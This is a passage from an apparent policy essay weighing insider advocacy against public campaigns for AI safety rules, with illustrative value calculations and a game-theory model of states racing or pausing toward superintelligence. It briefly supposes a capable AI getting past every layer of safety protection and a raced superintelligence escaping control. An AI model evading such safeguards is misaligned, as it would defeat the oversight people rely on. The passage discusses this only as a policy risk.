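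Charbel concedes that if the United States refuses to engage through the end of 2028, much of CeSIA's strategy has to wait. He wants anyone who can work inside the White House to do so. He adds in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that a president's opinion is roughly the average of his advisers' opinions, so advocates should brief the hundreds of people around the decision makers. That advice is reasonable for most governments, but it fits Trump less well on this subject because some of his closest advisers have money or careers in AI.

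Even where governments were friendlier to AI safety, industry had more access to them than safety groups did. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* counts at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 through 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is rough because ControlAI concentrates on ordinary members of parliament. Still, a safety group that relied on meeting British ministers would be competing with industry for their time.

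### Who turns pressure into law?

Public campaigns seldom include a draft law. In his debate with Dean Ball, Tegmark suggested that a law could set safety standards without defining superintelligence. Ball replied that aircraft makers satisfy regulators by meeting many layers of specific requirements, such as the chemistry of turbine blades and the rules suppliers follow, rather than by proving that a plane won't crash. The transcript is in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, whose host signed the October 2025 statement but thinks this exchange supports Ball's point that turning the statement into policy will be hard.

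Writing those layers takes expertise that public anger doesn't supply, which is why r drops to 0.05 in the last row of the table. If insiders could raise it back to 0.2 by drafting a workable rule in advance, they would add 0.02 × 0.15 × 5 = 0.015 to the value of the public campaign. With the 0.01 from their own meetings, their effort would be worth 0.025, more than the public campaign, even though officials rarely listened to them.

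Public pressure can also make insider work more valuable. If a public campaign made officials curious enough to double a from 0.1 to 0.2, it would add 0.01 to the value of insider work. There has not been enough pressure to require DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that print DNA check orders for dangerous sequences. Specialists have recommended this requirement for years and the AI Action Plan mentioned it, but screening was still not mandatory in mid-2026, as Charbel complains in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*.

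Britain's Climate Change Act had both kinds of support. In 2005, Friends of the Earth started its Big Ask campaign for one specific law. About 200,000 people wrote to their members of parliament, and 412 members signed a motion for the law. The government announced a bill after 18 months, and it became law in 2008. A pause on AI would be harder to win, because the Big Ask had 120 to 150 staff and a public that already accepted climate change. But the campaign shows how much a precise request can raise r.

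ControlAI does some of its own drafting. In March 2026, a British MP used its input to write an amendment that would let a minister order data centers or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. PauseAI relies more on other people's work. In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a defender of PauseAI told a researcher that the group's meetings with politicians could not work without technical research to cite.

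### Does urgency favor insiders?

People who expect superintelligence within a few years should multiply the model's value for each kind of effort by the chance that it brings results in time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this chance is 0.8 for insiders and 0.3 for the public campaign. At a = 0.1, insider effort is then worth 0.008 and public effort 0.006, so insider effort now comes out ahead. Insiders can work on a bill that a legislature is already considering, whereas a campaign may need years to make an issue matter to voters, and then an election.

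Public pressure could again become the better use of effort for two reasons. Public attention sometimes rises within a week, as it did after the Hugging Face breach, and a campaign that is ready can use that week. And an insider who works slowly may still be earning an official's trust when the deadline passes.

The insiders' quick wins also may not help against the system people fear. Charbel defends modest rules as imperfect layers of protection. Three layers that each fail 20 percent of the time all fail together only 0.8 percent of the time, if the failures are independent. He admits that a sufficiently capable AI might use the same ability, such as long-range planning, to get past every layer, in which case the three together fail as often as one. He replies that a layer might at least catch an AI misbehaving and so create the political will for something stronger. The value of insider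 work then depends partly on how the public reacts afterwards.

### Can people and money switch sides?

Charbel's method depends on reputation, which an organization can't build quickly. ControlAI claims that its method depends much less on rare talent. In Canada, one employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. lgonza, who belongs to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, reports that about three people in Britain recruited 125 parliamentarians in sixteen months, faster than most earlier British campaigns in the comparison. These results suggest that a beginner can learn to brief legislators. They are weaker evidence that an advertising manager could advise a cabinet, or that ControlAI's tenth American hire would get as many meetings as its first, a question that a commenter on the funding plan raised.

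Legal rules also restrict how money can be used. ControlAI's American branch is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can lobby freely, so gifts to it are not tax-deductible. PauseAI US is a separate legal entity from the global organization partly because of American lobbying rules. A foundation that funds research therefore can't always move that grant to a campaign. A donor who stops funding insider work for two years may also find in 2029 that the people who knew the officials have taken other jobs.

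### Do public attacks cost insiders their access?

Charbel thinks bluntness is safer in a legislature, where an advocate who offends one member can try hundreds of others. In an executive branch, three or four people who all know each other may make the decision, so one angry meeting could lead them to shut out everyone who works on AI safety. Groups with similar names also share a reputation. One commenter on the social movement essay told PauseAI that its conduct reflects on PauseAI US, whatever their legal status.

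In the model, a public attack that lowered a from 0.2 to 0.1 would reduce the value of insider work by 0.01, half the value of the public campaign itself. But nobody has measured how often public attacks have this effect, and the available cases are mixed. ControlAI talks about extinction in public and still briefed the British prime minister's office. Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon, and Amodei still met with Trump. But neither is a small nonprofit that embarrassed a minister, and the news would rarely report it if such a group lost access.

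Quiet advisers can damage access too. Commenting on Charbel's essay, a critic who works in French policy pointed out that nobody sees a bad private memo, so nobody corrects it, and the official may stop listening to the field. The critic also worried that a trusted adviser avoids raising anything unwelcome. Charbel agrees that at some point an insider has to say what he believes about the risks or become a sycophant.

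### Does asking for a ban help or hurt moderate rules?

Elmore expects the demand for a pause to make moderate requests look reasonable, and some experiments on radical flanks suggest she is right, as long as people can tell the radical and moderate groups apart. Charbel worries that campaigners who want a moratorium will neglect incident reporting or transparency rules that a government would pass. Miotti and colleagues, by contrast, worry that politicians under pressure will choose a half-measure and consider the matter closed.

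ControlAI is more flexible in practice than in theory. It asks British parliamentarians to sign a statement that calls only for binding rules on the most powerful systems, which a lawmaker can support without supporting a ban. This suggests that a group can keep an ambitious goal while making moderate requests, which answers part of Charbel's complaint.

The harm is more likely when opponents can treat every safety rule as a first step toward the ban. A White House adviser already called the October statement a "Stop AI" letter. Moderates can reduce this risk by publishing the exact text of the rules they want, so that legislators can show it contains no ban.

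### Would rival states ever agree to stop?

The worth of a prohibition, w, depends heavily on whether other countries would join. Critics say that each state does better by racing, no matter what its rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, including Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director.

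In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a winner that raced loses control of its superintelligence 15 percent of the time. Pausing removes that danger completely. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states C. A further number, σ, measures how uncertain the outcome of the race is. If the states are equally capable, each prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

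C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × 0.5 − 1.

With the paper's first settings, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the threshold is about 1.6. A safe loss is then worth 0, so each state must consider a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good before it will pause alongside its rival. According to a companion formula, it would pause while the rival races only if C were at least about 8.9. Below 1.6 both states race, and above 8.9 both pause. In between, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause and races if it doesn't.

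A lead makes agreement harder. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice. The leader would pause even against a racing rival once C passed about 1.4, but the laggard would join the pause only once C passed about 3.6. At C = 2.5, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, as American critics of a pause expect China to do.

These results rest on generous assumptions. In the model, neither state cheats, and a pause makes superintelligence perfectly safe. One of the two states then builds it, so the pause is a delay, not a permanent ban like the one Sanders proposed. One state always wins the race, although Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. They acknowledge other simplifications: there are only two states, each moves once and acts as a single decision-maker,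 and neither can continue more carefully instead of stopping. They expect that more countries would make a moratorium harder to sustain, and note that a governing party may care more about the next election than about its country's long-term interest.

States also act on their estimates of C, and Roussel and colleagues argue that these estimates are rising. The government actions they cite are from 2023 and 2024, including Biden's executive order and the first safety summits. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend had already reversed in the US government by the time they wrote.

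Some commenters on ControlAI's plan feared that warning governments would start a race, just as early warnings about AI had helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. "Politics also worked very well for creating atomic weapons," one wrote. Miotti's side replied that after those early warnings, entrepreneurs and researchers had merely kept doing their usual jobs, and that democratic decisions involve many people, which favors caution.

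The game theory partly supports this fear. An official who learns that superintelligence could kill everyone may raise C, but one who also learns that it is close and immensely powerful may raise W and lower σ. Lowering σ from 0.2 to 0.1 roughly doubles the threshold for a joint pause between equal rivals, from 0.8 to 1.6. Trump clearly accepts that superintelligence would be immensely powerful, since he says that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

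A government that puts C below the lower threshold needs persuading, and frightened voters may do that better than a memo. Between the thresholds, both governments would already stop if they trusted each other, so more public pressure would add little. A reliable way to check what the other country's chips are doing would help much more, and engineers and diplomats would have to develop it mostly out of public view.
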